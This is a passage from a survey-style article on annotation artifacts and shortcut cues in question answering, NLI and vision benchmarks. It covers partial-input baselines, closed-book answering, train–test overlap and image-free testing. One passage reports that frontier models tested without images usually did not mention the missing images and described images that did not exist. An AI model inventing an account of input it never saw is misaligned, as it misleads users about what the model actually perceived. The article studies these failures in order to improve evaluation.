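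When there are many possible answers, a model also has fewer examples of each to learn from. A third of SNLI's hypotheses are contradictions, so a model has many chances to learn that "not" often appears with that label. In question answering, it may never be given another question whose answer is "bamboo sticks", so it would have little chance to learn any wording typical of such questions.

This does not mean that a question carries less information than a hypothesis. Suppose that there are 100 equally likely answers and that the question rules out all but five. It has then supplied

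log₂ 100 − log₂ 5 ≈ 6.64 − 2.32 = 4.32 bits

which is more than the 1.58 bits needed to identify an SNLI label. But a model that guesses among the remaining five answers is right only 20% of the time. The protection comes from the uncertainty that remains, so low mutual information is the wrong thing to look for in a question.

How much uncertainty remains depends on the answer format. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* that shortcuts "almost always" arise because a model can search a limited set of outputs for simple patterns that lead to the right one. They extend this criticism to span extraction, which they consider effectively multiple choice with around 100 options, or many fewer if the model can tell which spans are likely answers.

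The bamboo-stick premise, for example, has 13 words, so it contains 13 × 14 / 2 = 91 unbroken stretches of one or more words. Most of them, such as "to two" or "sticks talking", could not answer any sensible question. The premise has only four noun phrases: "a woman", "bamboo sticks", "two men" and "a loading dock". Of these, bamboo sticks are the most obvious thing to sell, so a model could answer the question without working out who is doing what.

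Longer passages contain more spans. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, count over 2,000 possible answer spans in each of their blocks of Wikipedia text. The estimate of 100 makes more sense as a count of plausible answers than of all possible ones. Even so, a long passage may offer little protection against shortcuts. If a question begins "What year" and the passage mentions only one year, a model can ignore everything else.

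This objection to the claim that question answering is safe also supports part of the original argument. If small output spaces cause shortcuts, then a task with three labels should be more prone to them than one with 100 plausible spans. Gardner and colleagues expect free-form answers to reduce shortcuts dramatically, especially when the answer does not appear in the passage.

Free-form answers are harder to score, however, and a large output space does not help much if generic text can score well. Rogers and colleagues give the example of ELI5, a dataset of long explanations from the internet forum Reddit. Models can get high scores on ELI5 for word overlap with the reference answers even when they base their answers on irrelevant documents.

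Some question answering datasets have small output spaces by design. Yes/no questions have only two possible answers, while SNLI has three labels. Many datasets of questions about images allow only answers that occur in the training set, which turns the task into classification. Common answers can then correlate with common phrasings of the questions. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) cites several studies in which models did fairly well on such questions without the image.

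### When is a correlation a cue?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues assume that no single word should predict the label. Their statistical test accounts for how often a word occurs, so it detects common words that are weakly associated with one label, which a ranking by PMI would miss.

Models seem to learn even these slight associations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically with the 50 most weakly linked. The model gave the label a higher probability when it saw the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, another model showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge,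 one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the words may have a different effect in a full sentence.

The test suits NLI better than span extraction because it requires labels that recur across examples. It also works for yes/no questions. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions from Google users, Gardner and colleagues found many words in the questions that appear more often with the answer "yes" than with "no". But they used an even split as the baseline, and about 62% of the answers in the training set are "yes" (Clark, Lee and colleagues, *BoolQ*, 2019). A word unrelated to the answer could therefore look like a cue.

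The test also works for multiple choice if the label is whether an option is right. For *Possible Stories* (2022), crowdworkers wrote several questions about the same set of options, so an option could be right for one question and wrong for another. Only 12 words were linked to the right options at a significance level of 1%, and none remained after a correction for vocabulary size. The other datasets in the comparison had more such words.

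Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether every such correlation is a fault in the data. Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlations to biased writers, but Eisenstein uses a toy model of restaurant reviews to show that they also arise without bias. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts praise, as "delicious" does. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would change whether a given review is favourable, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not.

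The second correlation is almost impossible to avoid. If 10% of both favourable and unfavourable sentences contain a negation, as in "isn't disappointing", then 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are favourable. To bring this down to 50%, reviewers would have to negate half of their sentences. Eisenstein concludes that single words will correlate with labels in nearly any realistic dataset, and that designers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations matter. The ones to remove are those like "pizza", where the word predicts the label but changing the word doesn't change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction, and argues that words like "delicious", which do affect the label, are more common in language tasks.

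Removing "not" from the bamboo-stick contradiction would change the label, so the word is more like "delicious" than "pizza". But NLI is supposed to be about the relation between two sentences, so a word in one of them should not give the label away. Eisenstein admits that neither statistical independence nor the effect of changing a word is enough to identify negation as a problem.

The word "when" predicts a date because of what it means, and better data collection would not change that. Gardner and colleagues make a similar exception in a test on grammar, where they do not count the link between "have" and "of" as an artifact because the rules of English almost determine how the two words combine. A question-only model that beats chance may therefore have learned only which kinds of answer go with which kinds of question. To show an artifact, researchers need evidence that the model can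 do better than this knowledge alone would allow.

### Questions from people who do not know the answer

An information-seeking question comes from someone who does not know the answer and has not seen the text that contains it. Several researchers have preferred such questions because they should contain fewer hints. *REALM* (2020), which introduced a model that looks up documents, used only these questions for evaluation, partly because writers who already have an answer in mind can leave artifacts in their questions. Clark and colleagues make the most direct comparison with NLI. They argue that BoolQ's questions are more independent of the text than NLI hypotheses are, even hypotheses that come from exams or summaries instead of crowdworkers, because the people who wrote the exams and summaries knew the text.

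Examples from Lee and colleagues show the hints clearly. A question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from the web, asks what the "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz" called his home in Hollywood. The writer knew the answer and added a description that helps find it. A question from Natural Questions asks only what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for.

Lee and colleagues tested whether these hints make a difference. They gave systems questions without passages, so the systems had to find the answers in Wikipedia. One system searched with BM25, a standard method that matches words in the question with words in the text. The other, ORQA, learned how to search from questions and answers. Both then used similar models to pick out the answer. The table below shows the percentage of test questions each system answered exactly right.

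| Dataset | Did the writer know the answer? | Word matching (BM25) | Learned search (ORQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7% | 36.4% |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3% | 30.1% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| SQuAD | Yes, and had the passage | 33.2% | 20.2% |

Word matching did better only on the two datasets whose writers knew the answer, as you would expect if those writers put helpful words in their questions. But the size of the gap on SQuAD's test questions is misleading. Lee and colleagues attribute ORQA's poor result there to the fact that SQuAD's questions come from only 536 Wikipedia articles. On the development questions, word matching led by only 28.1% to 26.5%. The five datasets also differ in other ways, such as subject matter and size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the answer.

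More importantly, the hints in this experiment help a system find the right passage, but they don't necessarily reveal the answer to a system that has no passage. If a question copies half a sentence from Wikipedia, a question-only model might still be unable to complete the sentence.

Word overlap between a question and its passage is also an imperfect measure of what the question writer knew. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, calculated that on average 75% of the words in a SQuAD question appear in its passage. The figure is 73% for NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, even though its question writers did not know the answers. NewsQA's passages are several paragraphs long, and a longer text will contain more of a question's words by chance.

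Information-seeking questions have biases of their own. Because the person asking does not know the answer, someone else has to find it, usually with a search tool. Lee and colleagues warn that this favours whatever the tool returns. BoolQ, for instance, includes a question only if a Wikipedia page was among the first five search results. Lee and colleagues still consider the hints in SQuAD and TriviaQA a more serious problem for their purposes, but they doubt anyone could collect a truly unbiased dataset at a practical cost.

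### Asking as an everyday activity

People plausibly rely more on formulas when a task is unfamiliar, and few have ever done anything like the caption-writing task behind SNLI. By contrast, Demszky and colleagues call asking and answering questions "organic tasks that people perform in daily life". They make this remark to explain why question answering datasets are so numerous and require so many kinds of reasoning, not as a reason to expect fewer artifacts. Their check for artifacts in NLI examples that they had converted from questions is separate evidence.

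The remark also fits some datasets better than others. Rogers and colleagues point out that a person who wants to know something from a text at hand would normally just look instead of asking. SQuAD's workers had the paragraph in front of them, and according to *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, the incentives encouraged them to take part of it, rephrase it slightly and replace a noun phrase with a question word, which is also a formula that everyday life does not require.

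Instructions can influence question writers as they influenced SNLI's workers. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues trace common patterns in two question answering datasets, DROP and ROPES, to the workers' instructions. They expect that using more writers would reduce the effect of individual habits, since one person's may cancel out another's. It would help less with habits that all the writers pick up from the same instructions. They suggest prompting writers with images instead of text, or giving them random words to include.

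School exams are another everyday source of questions. Exam writers are often experienced, but they write for human students. Rogers and colleagues doubt that such questions are ideal for testing models, particularly when a model can find subtle patterns in a large training set. A student who sits one exam has no chance to discover, for example, that longer options are slightly more likely to be right.

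Natural questions also have disadvantages as a test. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. They add that search queries tend to involve less complex reasoning than some purpose-written questions, because people do not expect search engines to handle complex questions. A designer who wants to test a particular kind of reasoning may therefore have to ask people to write questions for it, which risks introducing artifacts.

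### Question answering is a format

All four differences depend on how people made a particular dataset, so we can't infer any of them from the label "question answering". In *Question Answering is a Format*, Gardner and colleagues compare "What is 2 + 3?", "What is the sentiment of this sentence?" and "Who killed JFK?", and remark that these have little in common except the question mark. They regard question answering as a way of presenting a problem to a machine, as classification and NLI are.

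They propose a simple check for whether the wording of the questions matters. If you could replace every question with a number and leave the task essentially unchanged, the model does not need to understand questions. Sentiment analysis fails this check, since one number could stand for "What is the sentiment?" throughout the dataset. WikiReading, in which a model reads a Wikipedia page and fills in facts for a database, also fails. Its designers could write a question for each type of fact, but a model with enough training data could memorise the questions. Datasets like these inherit whatever artifacts the underlying task has, even when presented as question answering.

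Turning an NLI example into a question does not by itself remove the cues to its answer. Gardner and colleagues note that anyone can make this change by rephrasing the hypothesis and accepting "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer. For example, the contradiction "The woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would become "Is it true that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks?" The writer still started from a label, there are still three possible answers, and the word "not" still suggests that the answer is "no".

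## How well are questions answered when the passage, image or question is removed?

On SQuAD, a leading 2018 model got almost no answers right without the passage. On fill-in-the-blank questions from children's books, another model of the period was right about half the time without the story. On the first large dataset of questions about photographs, a model without the photograph scored within eight points of one that had it. The range is therefore similar to that in NLI, where partial input reveals none of the answers in some datasets and more than half in others.

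### Five reading benchmarks

Kaushik and Lipton tested five datasets. Three consist of fill-in-the-blank questions, which a program makes by deleting a word or name from an existing sentence. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The model chooses among ten candidates of the same part of speech. In CNN, the passage is a news article that mentions 26 named entities on average, and the question is a one-sentence highlight of the article with one name missing. In Who-did-What, the question is the first sentence of a news article with a person's name missing, and the passage is a second article about the same events. The model chooses among only 3.5 candidates on average. The other two datasets are SQuAD and bAbI. The bAbI dataset is a set of 20 tasks whose stories and questions come from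 templates with a vocabulary of 150 words.

Kaushik and Lipton replaced the unwanted question or passage with a random or meaningless one instead of deleting it, so they could run existing models without changing the architecture. They used three:

- key-value memory networks, which look up stored pieces of the passage, for bAbI and the Children's Book Test
- the Gated Attention Reader, which goes over the passage several times before it chooses a candidate, for the fill-in-the-blank datasets
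- QANet, then among the best models on SQuAD, which selects a span

The table shows results for the Gated Attention Reader and, on SQuAD, for QANet. The last two columns give the share recovered. Chance is one divided by the average number of candidates, except on SQuAD, where it is about zero. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Share, question only | Share, passage only |
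|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 63% | 47% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 72% | 44% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 34% | 61% |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | 29% | 47% |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 5% | 19% |

For names in the Children's Book Test, the question-only share is the same as the hypothesis-only share for SNLI. For verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the story than with it (55.7% against 52.5% for verbs, and 56.9% against 55.2% for prepositions). This is not surprising, because a missing preposition depends mostly on the words around it. These questions don't require the story, but that isn't an annotation artifact, since nobody wrote the sentences with an answer in mind.

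Even a model that uses the story may not need much of it. Kaushik and Lipton gave a version of the memory network only the last of the story's 20 sentences. Accuracy barely changed for names (22.6% to 22.8%) and rose for prepositions, but it fell by nearly four points for verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% for common nouns. The scores are low, so a better model might have gained more from the rest of the story.

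On bAbI, models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, though 50% means little on the tasks with yes/no answers. On task 2, the model scored 86% without the question and 100% with it, and on task 20 it scored 100% either way. On task 18, it scored 91% without the passage and 93% with it. On task 3, the passage-only model scored 60% and the full model 39%, which mainly suggests that the full model had not learned the task.

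### Anonymous names and selected spans

Kaushik and Lipton consider SQuAD and CNN better constructed than the others, and they suggest a reason for each.

CNN's designers anonymised every entity. With real names, a model could learn facts about particular people from the training articles and then fill in a blank after "President" without reading the passage. Who-did-What keeps the real names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about them. But they did not test the same dataset with and without names, and CNN also has many more candidate answers. After adjusting for chance, the question-only shares differ little, at 29% for CNN and 34% for Who-did-What.

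Anonymisation also doesn't hide how often or where a name appears, which may be why CNN's passage-only score is higher than its question-only score. Who-did-What's designers removed some questions to defeat simple strategies such as choosing the most frequent or first name, but the passage-only model still scored 52.2%.

For SQuAD, the suggested reason is span selection: the answer can be any stretch of the passage, so a model without the passage has no short list to choose from. This agrees with the argument that a large set of possible answers protects a dataset, but the two SQuAD scores need a closer look.

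The passage-only model got 10.9% of answers exactly right. SQuAD's workers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph, mostly with different answers. A model given only the passage can't tell which question is being asked, so it can expect to be right about a fifth of the time at best. The model scored about half of that, so it had evidently learned which spans people tend to ask about. Its score is low largely because each paragraph has several questions, which does protect the benchmark against passage-only guessing but has little to do with span selection.

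The question-only score is harder to interpret. Kaushik and Lipton filled each passage with random words and inserted the answers to all the relevant questions in random order. If these were the answers to the four or five questions on the same paragraph, a model that could tell them from the random words and guessed among them would be right about 20% of the time. Matching "when" to a date should raise this. QANet was exactly right only 0.6% of the time, so it apparently could not find the answers among the random words. The score is therefore weak evidence of how far a SQuAD question narrows down its answer.

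QANet also learned the task from SQuAD alone, so the experiment measures at most the cues that a model can pick up from SQuAD's training questions. It does not measure how many questions a model could answer from facts it had already learned. Such prior knowledge matters more for language models trained on Wikipedia.

### Answering from memory

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this test "closed-book question answering", after exams that students take without notes. They used T5, a Google language model that learns by filling gaps in text from the web. If it fills the gaps in a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, it might later be able to say when he was born. They then fine-tuned T5 on questions and answers without giving it any documents.

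The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, answered 32.6% of the Natural Questions test correctly without a passage. ORQA, which could search Wikipedia, had answered 33.3%. Accuracy rose with model size on all three datasets in the study. On TriviaQA, it rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the largest, and to 60.5% when the largest was given extra training in filling in missing names and dates.

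These scores probably understate what T5 could answer. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, and judged only 62% to be real errors. For instance, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, T5 named the Kennedy launch complex, which counted as wrong because the only accepted answer was "florida".

Closed-book scores may also be high because some test questions appear in the training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for such overlap in three datasets in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They compared answers automatically, and annotators checked 1,000 test questions per dataset for paraphrases.

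| Dataset | Test questions also in training | Test answers also in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Most of the repeated questions are nearly identical. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set with "does" instead of "plays". The designers removed exact duplicates but split the questions at random, so near-duplicates ended up in both the training and test sets.

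Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers on Natural Questions.

| System | Searches Wikipedia | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Yes | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | No | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
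| BART | No | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | No | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last system finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. It does as well overall as the language model BART, so BART's score comes mostly from memorising the training set. T5 gets 9.4% on questions with new answers, so it has some knowledge from elsewhere. But the gaps between columns exaggerate the effect of memorisation, because answers that never occur in training tend to be obscure. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, which can look up information, scores less than half as much on questions with new answers as on repeated questions.

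SQuAD has far less of this overlap, partly because its designers kept all the questions about an article on the same side of the split. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) found in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* that 24% of SQuAD's test answers and about 1% of its test questions also appear in the training set. BART, fine-tuned on SQuAD's questions and answers without the passages, got 1.5% right, compared with 23 to 30% on the three open-domain datasets.

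This result agrees with Kaushik and Lipton's low question-only score. It is better evidence that SQuAD's questions contain few cues strong enough to give the exact answer, because BART writes its answers instead of selecting them, which avoids the problem of the gibberish. It can't be treated as evidence about knowledge in general, since BART had trouble retaining facts. Training BART on all of SQuAD's passages beforehand raised its score only to 1.8%. When Wang and colleagues blanked out the answers in 6,020 passages that BART had just trained on, it restored about 4% of the answers.

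### Reading benchmarks and newer language models

Recent closed-book results for SQuAD vary widely. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, report that OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters correctly answered 2 to 6% of a selection of SQuAD questions without the passage. (They scored 36 to 61% on BoolQ, where only two answers are possible.) In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), closed-book SQuAD scores range from 11.2% for a model with 135 million parameters to 39.7% for one with 3 billion. Such small models are unlikely to know more than OLMo does, so the difference probably comes from the choice of questions, the training or the scoring.

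Comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Knowledgeless Language Models* compares ordinary models with models of the same size trained on anonymised text, which score between 0.4 and 1.9% on SQuAD. Nearly all of the ordinary models' success therefore depends on facts about named things rather than on the wording of the questions.

*NanoKnow* (2026) also finds that closed-book accuracy on SQuAD rises with model size. Supplying a passage that contains the answer multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest group of models and by 2.6 for the largest. Without the passage, the largest models were therefore nearly 40% as accurate as with it, even though they are small by current standards.

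A simple way to keep prior knowledge from helping a model on a reading test is to use passages newer than the model. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions from recent news. Open models answered 3 to 17% of them correctly without the article and 70 to 90% with it, and human annotators guessed 10% correctly before reading. Another way is to discard questions that models can already answer. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, gave 1,604 questions to three language models without the files and flagged any question that at least two of them answered correctly. The paper warns that the same models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions are too low by construction and therefore cannot show that the filter worked.

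A model can answer correctly without the passage because of prior knowledge, memorised questions or annotation artifacts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy on SQuAD cannot separate knowledge or guesswork from use of the text. The three causes need different remedies. If a model can answer "When was Roosevelt born?" from prior knowledge, the question is not defective, and a newer passage would help but rewording would not. Repeated questions require a better split between training and test data. Only annotation artifacts require changing how people write the questions or answers, and only they make a question-only score comparable with the hypothesis-only scores for NLI.

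### Questions about photographs

In *VQA*, a 2015 visual question answering paper by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, crowdworkers were asked to look at a photograph and write questions about it that would stump "a smart robot" and that needed the image to answer. Ten other workers then answered each question, and a model's answer earned full credit if at least three of them had given it.

The answers are free-form in principle, but the 1,000 most frequent cover 82.67% of them, so Agrawal and colleagues' model chose only among those 1,000. In effect, the task has a small set of labels, like NLI. About 38% of answers are "yes" or "no", and "yes" is the more common of the two.

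| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66% |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 37.54% |
| People, question only | 40.81% |
| Model, question only | 50.39% |
| Model, question and image | 57.75% |
| People, question and image | 83.30% |

The question-only model scored 50.39, compared with 57.75 for the full model and 29.66 for always answering "yes". It therefore achieved about 74% of the full model's gain over always answering "yes". This is more than the 63% for SNLI, partly because the full model was weak. On yes/no questions, adding the image raised the score by only about two points.

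The question-only model also scored almost ten points higher than people who could not see the image. People presumably have at least as much common sense as a 2015 neural network, so much of the model's advantage must come from regularities in the dataset. Some of that advantage may be trivial, such as learning which of two synonyms the workers preferred.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. This last pattern is a clear annotation artifact, because the question writers could see the photograph and few people would ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. By contrast, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana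 because most bananas are yellow.

Goyal and colleagues collected a second image for each question to weaken both kinds of cue. They showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The answer has to vary for the same question because a model can connect particular questions with particular answers even if all answers are equally common across the dataset.

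They trained and tested models on both the original and the balanced data. MCB was the best full model they compared. The simpler full model has almost the same architecture as the question-only model.

| Model | Original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Simpler full model | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
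| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

MCB lost about six points when the test data changed, which suggests that it relied on the cues even though it was given the image. Training on the balanced data recovered most of the loss, but the balanced training set is also about twice as large. With a balanced set of the original size, MCB reached only 56.08%. Goyal and colleagues also found that another model gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs after training on the original data and in 49.4% after training on the balanced data.

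The question-only model's share recovered, measured against the simpler full model, fell surprisingly little, from 77% to 69%. This is partly because workers could not find a second image for 22% of the questions. For the banana question, none of the available photographs showed a banana that wasn't yellow. Every 100 original questions therefore became about 178 examples. A question-only model gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it can get at most about 100 of the 178 right, or 56%. In practice the maximum is slightly higher, because in about 9% of cases the second image turned out to have the same answer as the first. The model's 43% is still a large part of that maximum.

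### Current vision benchmarks without the image

Ten years later, many benchmarks have the same weakness. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five current models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 widely used vision benchmarks, without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on the college-level questions of MMMU. Yuan and colleagues removed the 40.7% of questions on which average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions.

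*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four frontier models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. The models usually did not mention that the images were missing, and described images that did not exist. But the percentage is misleading because it includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% with images and guesses at random without them would keep half its accuracy. The table corrects for this on MMMU-Pro, taking chance accuracy as 25%.

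| Model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

These shares are still large, especially since MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which removes every question that any of the three models gets right without the image. Only 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions survived. Here too, guessing accounts for much of the effect. Three models choosing independently at random among four options would between them get

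1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58%

of the questions right, so the filter would remove more than half of even a perfect benchmark.

The wording of the prompt also affects these tests. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. They think the model was using hidden patterns when it behaved as if it had an image, though being told the image was missing may just have made it more cautious. Refusals can distort the results too. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro gets 41.4% on the video benchmark VideoMME without the video, although VideoMME's designers had reported a figure below 15%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model in the earlier test was probably declining to answer many questions.

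None of these prompting experiments separates knowledge from artifacts. Training a text-only model on the benchmark, as in a hypothesis-only test, comes closer. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers before this training. It may have learned some real medical frequencies, but radiologists know those too, so it was probably using patterns in how the questions and options were put together.

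Questions generated from templates can contain the same cues as questions written by people. Brown and colleagues found that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, an even higher proportion than in the original photograph dataset. They fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates, which raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Nearly all of the gain was therefore available from the text alone. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. On other tasks, removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points.

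A vision benchmark can largely prevent models from answering without the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 points on the easiest version of the questions, and no type of question remained easy. However, the test did not involve training a model on the benchmark's text, so it could have missed cues like those in VSI-Bench, where text-only models also score close to chance without such training.

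## Is it the question format that helps, or the way the data are written?

Most of the evidence points to the way people write the data, though few comparisons isolate it. SNLI and SQuAD, for example, differ in format, number of possible answers and what their writers had to do. Datasets that differ in only some of these ways are more informative. BoolQ has even fewer possible answers than SNLI but uses real questions, SciTail's NLI examples are made from questions, and SQuAD 2.0's question writers had something like a label to aim for.

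### Two possible answers, but real questions

In BoolQ, a model receives a passage and a question and answers "yes" or "no". If a small set of possible answers were enough to produce artifacts, BoolQ should have many artifacts.

Clark and colleagues collected the questions from Google searches, so nobody had to invent a question to fit an answer. They kept searches that were long enough and began with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can". An annotator judged whether each question was clear and factual before seeing any text. The annotator then looked for a passage in a Wikipedia article that answered the question, and marked the answer as "yes" or "no".

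Clark and colleagues think this division of labour also made the questions more demanding. One question asks whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage mentions only that she competed in the trials, so a reader can infer that she did not qualify, since the passage would have mentioned it if she had. Such a question is fairly easy to answer but would take a lot of thought to invent.

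Real yes/no questions also seem to lack the negations that signal contradiction in SNLI. Negation is rare in BoolQ's questions and passages, so a model usually has to infer a "no" from a positive statement that rules out a "yes". Questions about simple facts are rare too, and Clark and colleagues suspect this is because people who want to know Obama's year of birth ask when he was born, not whether he was born in 1962.

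BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, scored 64.5% on BoolQ from the question alone, 66.7% from the passage alone and 76.9% from both. Always answering "yes" scores 62.2%. The question alone therefore recovers about 16% of the improvement over that baseline, and the passage alone about 31%. The equivalent share for the hypothesis in SNLI is 63%. The passage may reveal more than the question because plain factual text, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article, tends to be paired with "yes" answers.

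These scores could understate the cues in BoolQ. In a sample of 200 questions, the answer was "yes" for 74% of questions about whether an event happened, compared with 55% of questions about whether something has a certain name or belongs to a certain category. The sample is too small to be sure this difference is real. Even if it is, a model that learned it would gain no accuracy, because "yes" is still the better guess for both types. BoolQ also has only 9,400 training questions, compared with about 550,000 examples in SNLI, so a model has much less opportunity to learn weak cues.

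Clark and colleagues also tested whether training a model on another dataset first improves its score on BoolQ. Their model, which was simpler than BERT, scored 69.6% when trained on BoolQ alone. Training it on MultiNLI first raised this to 75.6%, although MultiNLI consists of pairs of statements. SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, a collection of exam questions, look more like BoolQ, but training on them first gave only 69.8% and 68.4%. In preliminary tests, rewriting BoolQ's questions as statements did not make MultiNLI any more useful. The format therefore seems to have little effect on what a model can carry over from one dataset to another. Models also evidently learn more from MultiNLI than its artifacts.

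### Turning questions into statements

If the question format itself keeps cues out, converting questions into NLI examples might introduce them. Demszky and colleagues built a system that does this conversion by combining a question and an answer into a statement, so that "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor". The statement is the hypothesis and the original passage is the premise. A right answer gives an entailment, and a wrong option from a multiple-choice question gives a non-entailment. There are only two labels because a wrong answer does not always contradict the passage.

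To look for artifacts, they repeated some of Gururangan and colleagues' SNLI analyses on 2,000 examples based on MovieQA, a multiple-choice dataset about film plots. The words most typical of non-entailments were "all", "police", "york", "car" and "can", none of which is a negation. The length of a hypothesis was almost unrelated to its label.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Demszky and colleagues did not train a hypothesis-only classifier, which could pick up many small cues that a list of five words per label would miss. The labels are also imperfect. Crowdworkers who read the passages thought about a fifth of the statements made from wrong answers were likely true.

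The sample's design also limits what it can show about questions. Each question appears once with its right answer and once with a wrong one, so its wording cannot favour either label. Any cue would have to come from the answer, so this is mainly a check on MovieQA's answer options.

SciTail, an NLI dataset made from science questions, does contain cues to the label. Experts combined the questions and answers into statements such as "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". Software then paired each statement with sentences from science texts, and crowdworkers judged whether each sentence supported the statement. Poliak and colleagues trained a model on the statements (the hypotheses) alone. It scored 66.6% on the test set, compared with 60.0% for the majority baseline and 77.3% for the best full-input model, so it achieved about 38% of the full-input model's gain over the baseline.

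The size of the gain is uncertain. The hypothesis-only model also scored 66.56% on SciTail's development set, but the majority baseline there is only 50.4%, so the gain is 16 points instead of 6.5. The two scores match to two decimal places, which is odd given how much the sets' label mixes differ, and one of them may be a misprint.

SciTail's cues cannot come from crowdworkers writing sentences to fit a label, because they only judged finished pairs. Poliak and colleagues did not identify the cues. One possibility is that some facts appear in many science texts, so the software is more likely to find a sentence that supports them. A model could then do better than the baseline by learning which facts are common.

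### Questions written to have no answer

SQuAD 2.0 keeps the question format but changes the writer's task. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added to SQuAD 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs do not answer. A system has to recognise these questions and decline to answer them.

Rajpurkar and colleagues had two aims for these questions, and each was meant to block a shortcut:

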